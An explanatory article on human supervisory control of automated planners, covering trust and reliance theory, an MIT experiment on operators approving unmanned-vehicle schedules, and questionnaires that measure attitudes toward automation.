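# Prior attitudes toward automation and willingness to follow automated plans one is asked to supervise

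## What it means to supervise an automated plan

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it run and steps in when necessary, without operating it by hand. Airline pilots, ships' officers and process plant operators all do some of this work. They also have opinions about automation, often formed before they first used the system they supervise. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked whether those opinions affect what supervisors do. The question is important where software needs a person's approval to act.

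An operator might be responsible for four unmanned vehicles that search a stretch of coast without anyone steering them. An automated planner, software that assigns and schedules the vehicles' tasks, has two searching the north, one following a boat and one returning to refuel. When another boat is reported in the south, the planner computes a new schedule and a prompt for approval appears on the operator's screen. The old schedule stays in force until she approves the new one. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, reproduces the display of a comparable system, on which one person oversees four unmanned aircraft and green triangles indicate the costs of planned operations.

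The operator can ignore the prompt, perhaps because the current schedule looks fine or because she is focused on one vehicle's camera. She can open the proposal and approve it as it stands, or change it before approving it, for example by sending a different vehicle south. She can also act without a prompt by adding a search task that the planner never proposed. Her opinion of automation could influence any of these choices, but the direction is hard to predict. Someone who dislikes automation might ignore the prompts, or might open every one to check the software's work.

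So it helps to have separate terms for considering a plan and agreeing to it. Consent to replanning means opening and considering a proposed plan when prompted, whatever happens to the plan afterwards. Following a plan means approving it or leaving it in force. An operator could consent to replanning every time and still follow almost none of the plans.

### The supervisor's work

Chen and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five things that supervisors do, usually in this order: plan the course of action, instruct the automation, monitor it, intervene to correct it, and learn from the outcome for next time. In the coastal search, the operator decides what matters (for example, boats before empty water), enters that as priorities, watches the map, changes a schedule that has gone wrong, and gets a better idea of when the planner's schedules are good. Chen and colleagues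 note that how much she has to monitor and intervene depends on how well she planned and instructed.

Armed forces want this arrangement because it lets one person supervise several vehicles. Its known problems include operators relying too much on the automation, losing track of the situation, and losing the skill to do the job manually when the automation fails.

Software varies in how much it may do alone. A common scale, which Chen and colleagues reproduce from Parasuraman and others, has ten levels. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4, it suggests one course of action, and at level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person. The planner in the coastal search works at level 5.

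An operator who does nothing blocks the new plan at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. The number of plans people followed is therefore weak evidence of their opinions unless one knows what the software does when they don't respond.

### Compliance and reliance

The standard vocabulary for responses to automation comes from research on alarms. In the 2004 theoretical paper *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system: compliance, which is acting when the system signals that one should, and reliance, which is refraining from action or precaution as long as the system gives no signal.

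Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit warning for carburettor ice, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies with the warning system by acting against the ice when a warning appears, and relies on it by skipping the check for ice when there is no warning.

A pilot can have good reason to show low compliance with a warning but high reliance on it, or the reverse, and a single score for "trust in the warning" would describe neither case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ice forms on 100 of every 1,000 flights. An oversensitive warning lights up on 99 of those 100 flights, but also on 300 of the 900 flights without ice. When it is lit, the chance of ice is 99 in 399, or about one in four. When it is dark, the chance is 1 in 601. The pilot has reason to look again before believing a lit warning and almost no reason to worry about a dark one, so compliance is low and reliance is high.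 Suppose instead that the warning is not sensitive enough, and lights up on only 60 of the 100 icy flights and on 9 of the others. There is now ice on 60 of the 69 flights when it is lit, and on 40 of the 931 flights when it is dark, or about one in 23. This pilot should act at once when the warning lights up and keep checking when it does not, which means high compliance and low reliance.

In general, let *b* be the share of flights with ice, *h* the share of those flights on which the warning lights up, and *f* the share of ice-free flights on which it lights up. The chance of ice when the warning is lit, called the positive predictive value, is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), and false alarms lower it. The chance of no ice when the warning is dark, called the negative predictive value, is (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*), and missed hazards lower it.

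Meyer, who introduced the terms compliance and reliance, suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that they might be dimensions of users' trust. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) use both terms only for observable behaviour, with no claim about what caused it. Their usage is more helpful here because if reliance is by definition a kind of trust, nobody can find out whether trust leads to reliance.

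The planner's prompt to replan combines an alarm with a recommendation, so compliance can mean two things. An operator complies with the alarm by opening the proposal, and with the recommendation by approving it unchanged. Leaving the vehicles on their current schedule between prompts is reliance, because the operator assumes that the schedule is still good if no prompt has appeared.

Other authors define these terms differently. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, describes reliance as not trying to override the automation, even when it makes mistakes, but measures it as how long a pilot keeps the automation switched on. It also separates delegation, where the person hands over a task unprompted, from compliance, where the person does so after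 a prompt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on AI advice, uses "reliance" to mean accepting a recommendation, which would be compliance in Meyer's scheme. Two experiments can therefore report opposite results about "reliance" without contradicting each other, because they may have measured different behaviours.

### Attitude, trust, intention and behaviour

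*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the most influential account of what happens before the behaviour. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. By this definition, someone who does not depend on the planner, or who can foresee exactly what it will do, has no occasion to trust it.

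Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, choosing among rival definitions. The most cited one at the time, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's work on relations between people, made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Some writers identified trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See distinguished these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In the coastal search, the operator may believe that the planner handles fuel well and weather badly. Her attitude is how favourably she regards the planner based on such beliefs. Her intention might be to accept its schedules on calm days, and her behaviour is what she does when the prompt lights up.

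The main reason to keep the steps apart is that things can go wrong at each one. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour. An operator who ignores a prompt may be suspicious of the planner or just busy, and her keystroke log would look the same in both cases.

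The word "attitude" covers several things that researchers measure with different questionnaires. A prior attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of automation that a person holds before using the system in question. Propensity to trust is a narrower concept, a person's stable tendency to trust automated systems in general. State trust is trust in one particular system at one moment, and it changes with experience. An operator with a high propensity to trust could have a poor opinion of military planning software because a colleague complained about it, yet have considerable state trust in a particular planner after an hour in which every schedule worked.

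### Where a prior attitude enters

Hoff and Bashir offered the usual map of these differences in 2015. They divided trust in automation into dispositional, situational and learned layers.

Dispositional trust is the same as propensity to trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as road and weather conditions for a driver, and on the person's temporary states, such as self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, and Hoff and Bashir divide it by when the person acquired that knowledge. Initial learned trust exists before the first use. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programming tools, lists experience with similar systems, brand reputation and an understanding of the technology among the sources of this trust. Dynamic learned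 trust forms during use.

A prior attitude therefore has two parts. The operator's feeling about automation in general belongs to the dispositional layer, while what she has heard or assumed about planners like this one belongs to initial learned trust. Authors do not always separate the two. Ranes and colleagues, for instance, speak of low "trait" trust in an operator who has heard from peers that a system is unreliable, which Hoff and Bashir would count as learned. The difference matters for training because a briefing can correct a rumour but can hardly change someone's personality.

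From there the model runs in a loop. The trust a person brings shapes their initial strategy for relying on the system. Using the system produces results that alter dynamic learned trust, which changes how far the person relies on the system next. *More Than a Feeling*, a paper on trust in service robots, hypothesizes more specifically that propensity affects dynamic trust through initial trust. On that view, a person's disposition affects later trust only by setting their initial trust.

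Theory predicts that a prior attitude matters most at the beginning. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, in *Do you still trust me?*, cite Hoff and Bashir for the claim that dispositional trust has the most influence before a person has interacted with the automation. Lee and See make a similar point about trust between people, saying that general expectations matter most in ambiguous situations and less as the relationship continues.

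Their account of the basis of trust helps to explain why. People can base trust on performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Before the first schedule arrives, the operator has not seen this planner perform, so she has to go by its reputation, what she understands of its method, and what she thinks its designers wanted. As she sees more of its performance, her trust can come to depend on that instead.

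That prediction assumes that the operator looks at the proposals. If she ignores every prompt, she learns very little about their quality, so an unfavourable attitude could go uncorrected. A favourable attitude is more open to correction, because the bad plans she approves have consequences on the map. The three-layer model is consistent with a prior attitude lasting if it leads the operator to avoid the evidence.

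### Trusting too much and too little

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how well the system performs. Over-reliance is following automation when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Older papers often call roughly these two failures "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See illustrate over-reliance with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They illustrate under-reliance with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefits.

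Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose 80 of a planner's 100 proposals are sound, and an operator knows this but cannot tell which ones. If she approves 80 at random, she will on average make 32 errors, approving 16 bad plans and rejecting 16 sound ones. Approving everything would produce only 20 errors. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis tie appropriate reliance to telling correct advice from incorrect advice case by case. Lee and See have a similar concept, specificity, which is the degree to which trust follows the capability of a particular function at a particular time. If a planner is more reliable on fuel than on weather, an operator who trusts it accordingly can make better decisions than one who knows only its average accuracy.

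### Operators and everyone else

All of this concerns an operator who decides on each plan individually. The operator sees the proposed plan, can change it, and usually learns the result. Most people who have opinions about autonomous systems do not supervise them in any of these ways.

Public acceptance is people's support for, or willingness to use, an autonomous system that they do not themselves supervise. A passenger in a driverless car decides only whether to get in, and may have no controls to use afterwards. A pedestrian who crosses in front of the car did not choose it at all. A voter who supports or opposes autonomous weapons is judging a whole class of machines, most likely without ever having seen one work. Public acceptance matters in practice because, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a technology that the public will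 not accept cannot reach its full potential.

The frameworks for operators only partly apply to these cases. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, a paper on fully automated driving, describes the trust of someone who has learned of such a system but not yet used it, and traces that trust to disposition and to indirect experience, such as information from other people. A prospective passenger is in that position until the first ride, but a voter may remain in it for life, never seeing the good or bad schedules that could change a first impression. Prior attitudes could well matter more among voters than among operators. But a voter's survey answer also reflects a judgement about who should be allowed to use such machines and for what, so a person can think a planner highly competent and still vote against arming the vehicles it directs.

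## An experiment in which most operators did not work with the planner as instructed

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put people in much the same position as the operator of the coastal search. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied how often a planner should prompt the person who supervises it. They told participants to consider the planner's new schedule at each prompt, but fewer than a third consistently did so. Poor performance was associated with disagreement with the planner about when to replan and with negative attitudes toward unmanned aircraft in general.

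Together, the two findings give some support to the idea that people who disliked drones ignored the planner and did badly as a result. That support is weaker than it first appears because of what the planner did and what counted as ignoring it.

### The vehicles and their planner

The system is called OPS-USERS, short for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance ("UxVs" are unmanned vehicles of any kind). *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes it in detail. One person supervises a helicopter-like drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone, all simulated in this experiment. An unknown number of targets move around the map, and each may be hostile, friendly or unknown. The mission is to find as many targets as possible,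 keep track of the hostile and unknown ones, and destroy the hostile ones.

The operator decides what the team should do, and the planner assigns the tasks to vehicles and schedules them. For example, the operator can request a search of a particular area but does not choose the vehicle. Only the operator can classify each target that a vehicle finds and approve each weapon launch. The planner handles all refuelling.

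The planner assigns tasks through a kind of auction. Each vehicle carries its own copy of the software, which picks the tasks that would add most to the score of that vehicle's plan. For each one, it sends the other vehicles a bid equal to the amount that task would add. The highest bidder gets the task, and bidding continues until no two vehicles have claimed the same one. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second.

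To search, the software instead divides the map into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing an undiscovered target. If a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of a cell, the software multiplies that cell's probability by 1 − *f*, so a 20% chance drops to 10% after a vehicle observes half the cell. Because targets move, the software also shifts some probability between neighbouring cells over time. A vehicle with time to spare takes the path with the greatest total probability of revealing an undiscovered target.

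The planner can plan only a short path, however, because computation grows exponentially with the path's length. In this experiment, it planned four waypoints ahead, so a vehicle could keep searching the area around it while a distant corner of the map remained unsearched. An operator looking at the whole map could notice the corner and create a search task there, which forced the planner to reallocate the vehicles. Because of this known weakness, operators were sometimes right to disagree with the planner.

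### From prompt to approval

In normal use, when the planner finds a schedule with a predicted score 10% higher than that of the current one, a "replan" button on the map screen turns green and flashes. Clicking it opens the schedule comparison tool, which shows three schedules as shapes. The grey shape on the left is the current schedule, the green one on the right is the planner's proposal, and the blue one in the middle is a working copy that the operator can change.

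Each shape has a rectangle at the top for the area that the vehicles would search, and three bars below it for the shares of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks that they would carry out. More colour means a better schedule, so the operator can quickly compare the three schedules without reading numbers.

The working copy starts identical to the proposal. Tasks the planner left out appear around the edge of the screen, and the operator can drag one into a triangle in the centre to ask whether the vehicles could fit it in. If they can, the planner computes a new schedule and the blue shape changes. If they can't, because of time, fuel or more important tasks, the task pops back out. The operator then accepts the proposal or the working copy, or cancels and keeps the current schedule.

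OPS-USERS sends the vehicles a new schedule only if the operator approves it, which puts the system at level 5 on the ten-level scale. When an operator ignored a prompt, new tracking and attack tasks had to wait until the operator next approved a schedule, and the vehicles had more time to search in the meantime. An operator who replanned rarely might therefore do worse on tracking and attack but better on search.

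Operators also had to stop watching the vehicles to consider a schedule, because the comparison tool replaced the map on their only screen. The experimenters used a single screen to imitate a person in the field with only a laptop.

For the experiment, the team replaced the 10% rule with a timer that lit the button and played a sound every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, give or take about five seconds. The planner could usually find a theoretically better schedule every ten seconds, and the experimenters held these back until the next prompt was due. This made the rate of prompting easy to control, but it made each prompt less informative, because the improved schedule might be only slightly better. Cummings, How and colleagues acknowledge that even a 1% gain counts as an improvement in planners of this type, while a person may reasonably be content with a schedule that is good enough. Some of the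 prompts that people ignored may not have been worth losing sight of the map for.

### Who responded to the prompts

The published analyses cover 31 participants, although *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis by one of the experimenters, gives the number as 33. Each person had about half an hour of training, which consisted of self-paced slides and a practice session. They then completed three ten-minute sessions, in an order that varied from person to person, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. These intervals work out at about 20, 13 and 5 prompts per session, respectively. Between prompts, the operators classified targets, approved launches, created search tasks and answered questions in a chat window.

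The experimenters set out to vary only the prompting interval. Earlier work had found that frequent prompts could overload operators. The new experiment likewise found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and, eventually, worse performance by the whole system.

After the experiment, the team ran a cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar people together, and found that only nine participants had followed the instruction to evaluate the planner's schedules when prompted. The team called these nine "consenters". The other 22 were either "dissenters", who essentially ignored the prompts, or "mixed consenters", who followed them only some of the time.

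The word "dissenter" referred to when an operator replanned, not to whether they rejected the planner's schedules. Operators could open the comparison tool at any time, with or without a prompt, and Hart describes the people who ignored the prompts as deciding for themselves when to replan. Cummings, Clare and Hart warn that operators who ignore the prompts and impose rapid replans of their own increase their workload and keep the vehicles from working at full capacity. Such operators are still using the planner. Because the tool always opened with the planner's latest proposal, a dissenter could have approved many of its schedules, possibly more than some consenters did.

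The consenters also departed from the timetable, replanning more often than prompted in the 120-second sessions. Hart took this as a sign that people find it hard to tolerate having little to do.

So the groups differ in how much people let the planner decide when they would look at a schedule. This measures how much they consented to replanning, not whether they followed the plan.

Consenters performed better than the other participants and, according to Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, also had a lower workload. Consenting may improve performance, but participants were grouped by what they did rather than assigned to consent or dissent, and several things could lead someone both to answer prompts and to perform well. A person who finds the interface easy has time to respond when the button flashes, whereas struggling to classify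 a target will make someone miss the prompt and perhaps the target as well. People who take instructions seriously might also have paid closer attention to everything else.

People may also have objected to the timetable. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), operators could adjust how often the system prompted them, and most did. Operators in the earlier experiment who would have changed this setting had a reason to ignore some of the prompts, whatever they thought of automation.

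### The consenters and the obedient operator

The nine consenters opened the planner's proposals when prompted, but on average they disagreed with about 30% of them and used the comparison tool to produce slightly different schedules. If the researchers had counted only schedules approved unchanged, their most cooperative participants would have looked uncooperative almost a third of the time.

To find out whether the changes helped, Cummings, How and colleagues compared the consenters with what they called a perfectly obedient operator. One person ran 27 trials, nine at each interval, opening the tool at every prompt, accepting each proposal unchanged, and never creating a search task unprompted. Each response generally took less than half a second because there was nothing to decide. The results are therefore close to what the planner would have achieved by itself, except that a person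 still had to classify targets and approve launches.

The consenters found over 20% more targets at every interval, and up to 50% more. They also covered up to 30% more of the map on average when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but the area covered did not differ significantly at 120 seconds. The planner's own searching had improved as the interval grew, probably because the vehicles had more time to search.

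At 120 seconds, the consenters had lost their advantage in area and searched about as much of the map as the obedient operator, but they still found more targets. Cummings, How and colleagues attribute this to people's judgement of when to revisit an area, as well as where to look next.

Human judgement did not measurably improve the other results. Once the planner had found targets, it kept track of them between 79% and 99% of the time, and the researchers detected no improvement from the operators' efforts. The consenters and the obedient operator destroyed almost the same number of hostile targets (p = 0.974, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 97% of the time if there were no real difference). This is unsurprising because destroying a target followed simple rules. Once the operator had classified it as hostile, the armed drone followed it until the order to fire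 arrived.

The figure of 50% could reflect the benefit of adding search tasks as well as that of changing 30% of the planner's schedules, because the obedient operator did neither. Search tasks were the operators' main way to compensate for the planner's short view, so they could account for much of the difference. The comparison cannot separate the two effects, and an operator who approved every schedule unchanged but kept adding search tasks might have done nearly as well as the consenters.

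The choice of participants also favours the human side. Cummings, How and colleagues used only the consenters' data, and said this was because the consenters had performed better than the other 22. The results show that some people working with this planner can do much better than it does without them. An average participant would have gained less, and the comparison does not show how the dissenters would have done against the obedient operator.

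The consenters were not working at their limit either. They were busy about 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier studies had found that performance can drop sharply. But they covered less of the map when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds, so the instruction to respond each time may have been a poor one at the fastest rate, even for the people who followed it best.

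### Attitude, military experience and gaming

The consenters played more video games than average, and none had military experience. The participants with military experience held negative attitudes toward unmanned vehicles. In the 2010 paper, negative attitudes were associated with poor performance, and video game experience was associated with more collaboration with the planner and, through that collaboration, better performance.

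These findings don't quite show that dislike made people ignore the prompts. People who ignored the prompts performed worse, and so did people with negative attitudes, but both could be true even if the two groups hardly overlapped. Military experience is what connects attitude to consent, since the consenters had none and the people who had it viewed the vehicles less favourably. Cummings, How and colleagues treat these two facts almost as one, joining them with "i.e." in a single sentence.

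Military experience could affect behaviour regardless of whether someone likes drones. A participant who had served might have had firm ideas about how to search an area, or been used to deciding when to review a plan. A few such people could produce the whole pattern. Surveys of soldiers are a better way to learn whether soldiers in general have a low opinion of unmanned systems, because they reach far more soldiers than this experiment did.

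Gaming raises a similar problem. Frequent video game players are used to watching a crowded screen and reacting quickly, which would help them answer prompts and find targets whatever they thought of automation. If the gamers were also mostly civilians, as seems likely from the make-up of the consenting group, then gaming, civilian background and a better opinion of the vehicles occurred together in the same few people. A sample of 31 is too small to separate their effects with any confidence.

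The surest way to separate the effect of attitude from the effects of factors associated with it is to change the attitudes of randomly chosen participants and nothing else. The 2010 experiment did not attempt this. Clare later tried to raise or lower operators' trust before a mission and found an effect among gamers (*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, 2013).

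Some of the participants' dislike of the planner probably arose during the sessions. Clare reports that about 35% of participants were frustrated by the planner, based on surveys they filled in after each session. Some did not understand what it was doing. One wrote that the automation was "not very smart" and did not share their priorities, and another complained that the algorithm's decisions conflicted with what they wanted the aircraft to do. These criticisms were fair, because the planner looked only four waypoints ahead. A participant who arrived with no opinion, watched the vehicles neglect half the map and then stopped answering prompts would be reacting to experience rather than to a prior attitude.

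Operators can be dissatisfied in this way and still perform well. Clare analysed a different experiment on the same system, in which 30 people each carried out two 20-minute missions. He compared the 11 missions in which the vehicles covered the most area with the 26 in which they covered the least. In the best missions, the operators replanned more often, created more search tasks and spent less time studying each new schedule. They were also less satisfied with the schedules. They gave their ratings after the mission, so it is unclear whether dissatisfaction led them to intervene or whether they learned what was wrong with the schedules by intervening. In the 2010 experiment, by contrast, an unfavourable opinion went with poor performance. One possible reason is that those participants were rating unmanned aircraft in general, while Clare's operators were rating schedules they had seen.

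It also matters how many people in the 2010 experiment had a negative attitude at all. Hart reproduces the question used in a follow-up study of the same system: "What is your perception toward unmanned vehicles?" The five possible answers ranged from "intense dislike" through "neutral" to "really like". The question was on a general form that also asked about topics such as age, sleep and computer games.

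Hart's thesis has a table of the answers from both studies, but the labels on its two rows appear to be swapped. In the row labelled as the follow-up, three people chose "intense dislike", the lowest answer, but according to Hart's summary statistics, nobody in the follow-up chose it. That row also adds up to 31, the number of participants in the 2010 analyses, whereas the follow-up had 30. The other row fits the follow-up's average of 3.7 out of 5.

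If the labels are indeed reversed, three participants in the 2010 experiment intensely disliked unmanned vehicles, 20 were neutral, eight liked them, and nobody chose either of the other two answers. "Negative attitudes" among those with military experience must then mean either that no more than three participants had served, or that those who had were merely less favourable than the rest.

On these numbers, dislike of the vehicles cannot explain why most people failed to follow the instruction. Only three people disliked them, so at least 19 of the 22 who did not consent were neutral or favourable. It would not be very surprising if all three were among the 22, because even if attitude had nothing to do with consent, the chance that three people picked at random from the 31 would all be in that group is (22 × 21 × 20) / (31 × 30 × 29), or about 34%.

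The explanation could still hold in a weaker form, in which people who liked unmanned vehicles were more willing to consent than people who were neutral. Eight people liked them and nine consented, so the two groups could overlap substantially. But the result would then be about enthusiasm, and would rest on the small difference between "neutral" and "like" on a single question. The answers could also change. Hart recruited for the follow-up from a very similar pool, and some participants who had taken part before had since changed their minds about unmanned vehicles. If the labels are swapped, opinion had become more favourable, with about 60% of the follow-up's participants liking the vehicles, compared with about a quarter in the earlier experiment.

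The question is also about vehicles, but an operator deciding whether to answer a prompt is responding to scheduling software. The participant who called the automation "not very smart" might have been happy with the drones.

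## How attitudes toward automation are measured

The MIT experimenters relied on a single question, which a participant could easily misread or answer carelessly. Psychologists usually have people rate several statements instead and average the ratings, so mistakes in individual answers partly cancel out.

Researchers have written dozens of questionnaires to measure attitudes toward automation. Some cover machines in general and others one particular system. Some are about whether automation is good to use, and others about whether it needs watching. A person's attitudes can differ across these topics, so a study that measures the wrong attitude can miss a real effect.

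### From answers to a score

In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) introduced a ten-statement scale of complacency potential, the attitudes thought to make a person likely to monitor automation too little. Five of the statements form a separately scored monitoring subscale. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and a high score means they see little need to watch automation.

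Two of the five statements are worded the other way round, so agreeing with them indicates a willingness to watch. The researcher reverses these answers before averaging by subtracting each one from 6. The table shows the calculation for invented answers from one operator, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring is a waste of time | 2 | 2 |
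| Running automation needs little attention | 3 | 3 |
| Watching automation takes time from better things | 4 | 4 |
| I should pay attention to how an automated aid performs (reversed) | 4 | 2 |
| I watch for errors even when I am busy (reversed) | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Merritt and colleagues' respondents averaged 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The operator's correct score of 2.6 is two-thirds of a standard deviation below that average. A researcher who forgot to reverse the two answers would place her the same distance above the average and describe a fairly watchful person as complacent.

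Reversed statements also reduce the distortion caused by people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 4 to all five statements scores 3.2 on this subscale, but would score 4.0 if all the statements were worded in the same direction. But people sometimes misread negative wording. In the same study, Merritt and colleagues left out another questionnaire's reverse-worded statements because they worked so badly.

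The operator's 2.6 is also only an estimate. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, rises toward 1 as people's answers to the scale's statements agree more closely. It was 0.77 for the monitoring subscale. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one person's score, is the standard deviation times √(1 − alpha), or 0.6 × √0.23 ≈ 0.29 here. A 95% range around her score runs from about 2.0 to 3.2. This range includes the average, so her score is not enough to conclude that she is more watchful than most people. Two operators' scores would have to differ by about 0.8 before one could be confident that the difference was real.

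Error of this kind matters less for the average of a large group, but it weakens correlations. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation times √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If an attitude and a behaviour truly correlate at 0.50, and the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.82, an attitude scale with a reliability of 0.77 gives an expected correlation of 0.40. With a reliability of 0.34, the figure for one part of an older scale in the 2019 study, the expected correlation is 0.26. In a sample of 31, the size of the MIT experiment, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. A study of that size using a scale with such low reliability would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.50.

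### Opinions of machines in general

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the older scale, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, in 1993, and most research on complacency potential has used it. They began with 100 statements about automation, which four readers familiar with the idea of complacency cut to 16. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. One statement is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller", and others mention video recorders and library card catalogues.

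Most of the statements are about whether machines are reliable, and few are about how closely people should watch them. But many later studies found that scores correlated with how well people performed or how many automation errors they caught.

The scale was less internally consistent in 2019 than in 1993. In 1993, the answers of 139 people fell into four groups, which Singh and his co-authors called confidence, reliance, trust and safety, with alphas between 0.82 and 0.95. In the 2019 sample, three of the four had alphas below 0.40, and neither four separate scores nor the single total that many researchers use fitted the data well. Some of the drop may be because Merritt and colleagues could obtain only 12 of the 16 statements, and because some of the machines mentioned in the statements had gone out of use.

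Merritt's earlier questionnaire, on the propensity to trust machines, avoids this problem by naming no devices. It has six statements, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", again rated from 1 to 5, with negative statements reverse-scored. In 2019 it had an alpha of 0.89, and a single score fitted the data well. But the average was 3.92, so most respondents were favourable, which leaves less room to distinguish enthusiastic respondents from merely content ones.

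One way to check the validity of a measure of propensity to trust machines is to test whether people who score high on it also trust particular systems more. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a study led by Australia's science agency CSIRO, people read descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly. Propensity to trust machines consistently predicted trust in the systems that performed well, but not in those that performed badly. Propensity to trust other people mostly did not predict trust in either kind of system.

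High trust in machines can also come from the perfect automation schema, the belief that automation either performs almost without fault or does not work at all. In 2015, Merritt and colleagues published a ten-statement scale that separately scores the schema's two parts, high expectations ("Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions") and all-or-none thinking ("If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken"). Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. When the scale's developers tested it, only all-or-none thinking predicted the loss of trust after errors.

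The two halves correlated at 0.05 and 0.38 in the two original samples but at 0.60 in 2019, when their alphas were also low, at 0.69 and 0.64. Because this relationship is unstable, adding them into one score would be risky. An operator who expects the planner to be nearly perfect might forgive a bad schedule as a rare exception, or might conclude that the planner is broken.

The most systematic attempt to replace these scales is the PTT-A ("propensity to trust in automated technology"). In *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) collected 609 statements from 52 existing trust questionnaires and found that many did not measure trust at all. Some, for example, were about enjoying a system. They sorted, rated and rewrote the statements to produce a pool of 47, from which they made a 14-statement scale and a six-statement short form. Respondents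 rate each statement from 1 to 5.

The PTT-A measures whether respondents believe that automated systems are competent, are benevolent and have integrity. It also measures whether respondents tend to give trust when the outcome is uncertain. One statement about competence in the item pool is "Automated technological systems are very capable." Participants considered about 35% of the benevolence and integrity statements unanswerable for machines, but Scholz and colleagues kept such statements because participants had still answered them in a meaningful pattern.

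The PTT-A was validated on 669 British adults. People with higher scores had more trust in two robots they saw on video and were more willing to use them. The PTT-A predicted both trust and willingness better than a matching scale of trust in other people did, and the two scales correlated at 0.45. When some participants answered again about a year later, their scores were fairly stable, as one would expect of a lasting disposition.

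Other questionnaires measure attitudes toward a narrower class of machine. The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Nomura and colleagues published in Japan in 2006, has 14 statements rated from 1 to 5, such as "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot." It gives separate scores for attitudes toward interacting with robots, their influence on society, and robots with emotions. Nomura's group later had people meet a humanoid robot and found that those with more negative attitudes tended to avoid communicating with it. Nervousness near a physical robot may have little relevance to the coastal operator, who sees only symbols on a map.

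Schepman and Rodway published the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale in 2020. It has 12 positive and eight negative statements, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous," each rated from 1 to 5. The positive and negative statements are scored separately, with the negative answers reversed. They validated the scale against a general questionnaire on readiness for technology and against people's comfort with particular uses of AI. Here too, a low score is ambiguous for anyone studying supervisors, because a person who thinks AI is dangerously capable can still expect its schedules to be excellent.

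### Welcoming automation and watching it

The 2019 study is the best evidence that opinions about using automation are distinct from opinions about watching it. Merritt and colleagues recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and removed 25 whose answers looked careless or were extreme outliers. The remaining 475 rated the ten new statements and completed the older questionnaires on complacency, propensity to trust machines and the perfect automation schema, as well as one on liking to multitask.

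Many of the new statements describe a busy person. Earlier experiments had found that people neglect automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and Merritt and colleagues suspected that almost everyone would claim to monitor it carefully if there were no other tasks.

They split the sample at random, looked for groups of related statements in one half, and confirmed the grouping in the other. Five statements concerned handing over work ("Automation should be used to ease people's workload") and became the alleviating workload subscale. The other five were the monitoring statements. The two scores correlated at only 0.14, so people who welcome help from automation are barely more likely than others to think it can run unmonitored.

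The older questionnaires mostly measure how much people welcome help from automation. Scores for alleviating workload correlated at 0.54 with the 1993 Complacency-Potential Rating Scale and at 0.56 with propensity to trust machines, while scores for monitoring correlated at 0.05 and 0.16. Research that used the 1993 scale to identify people who would neglect their monitoring may therefore have identified people who like using machines.

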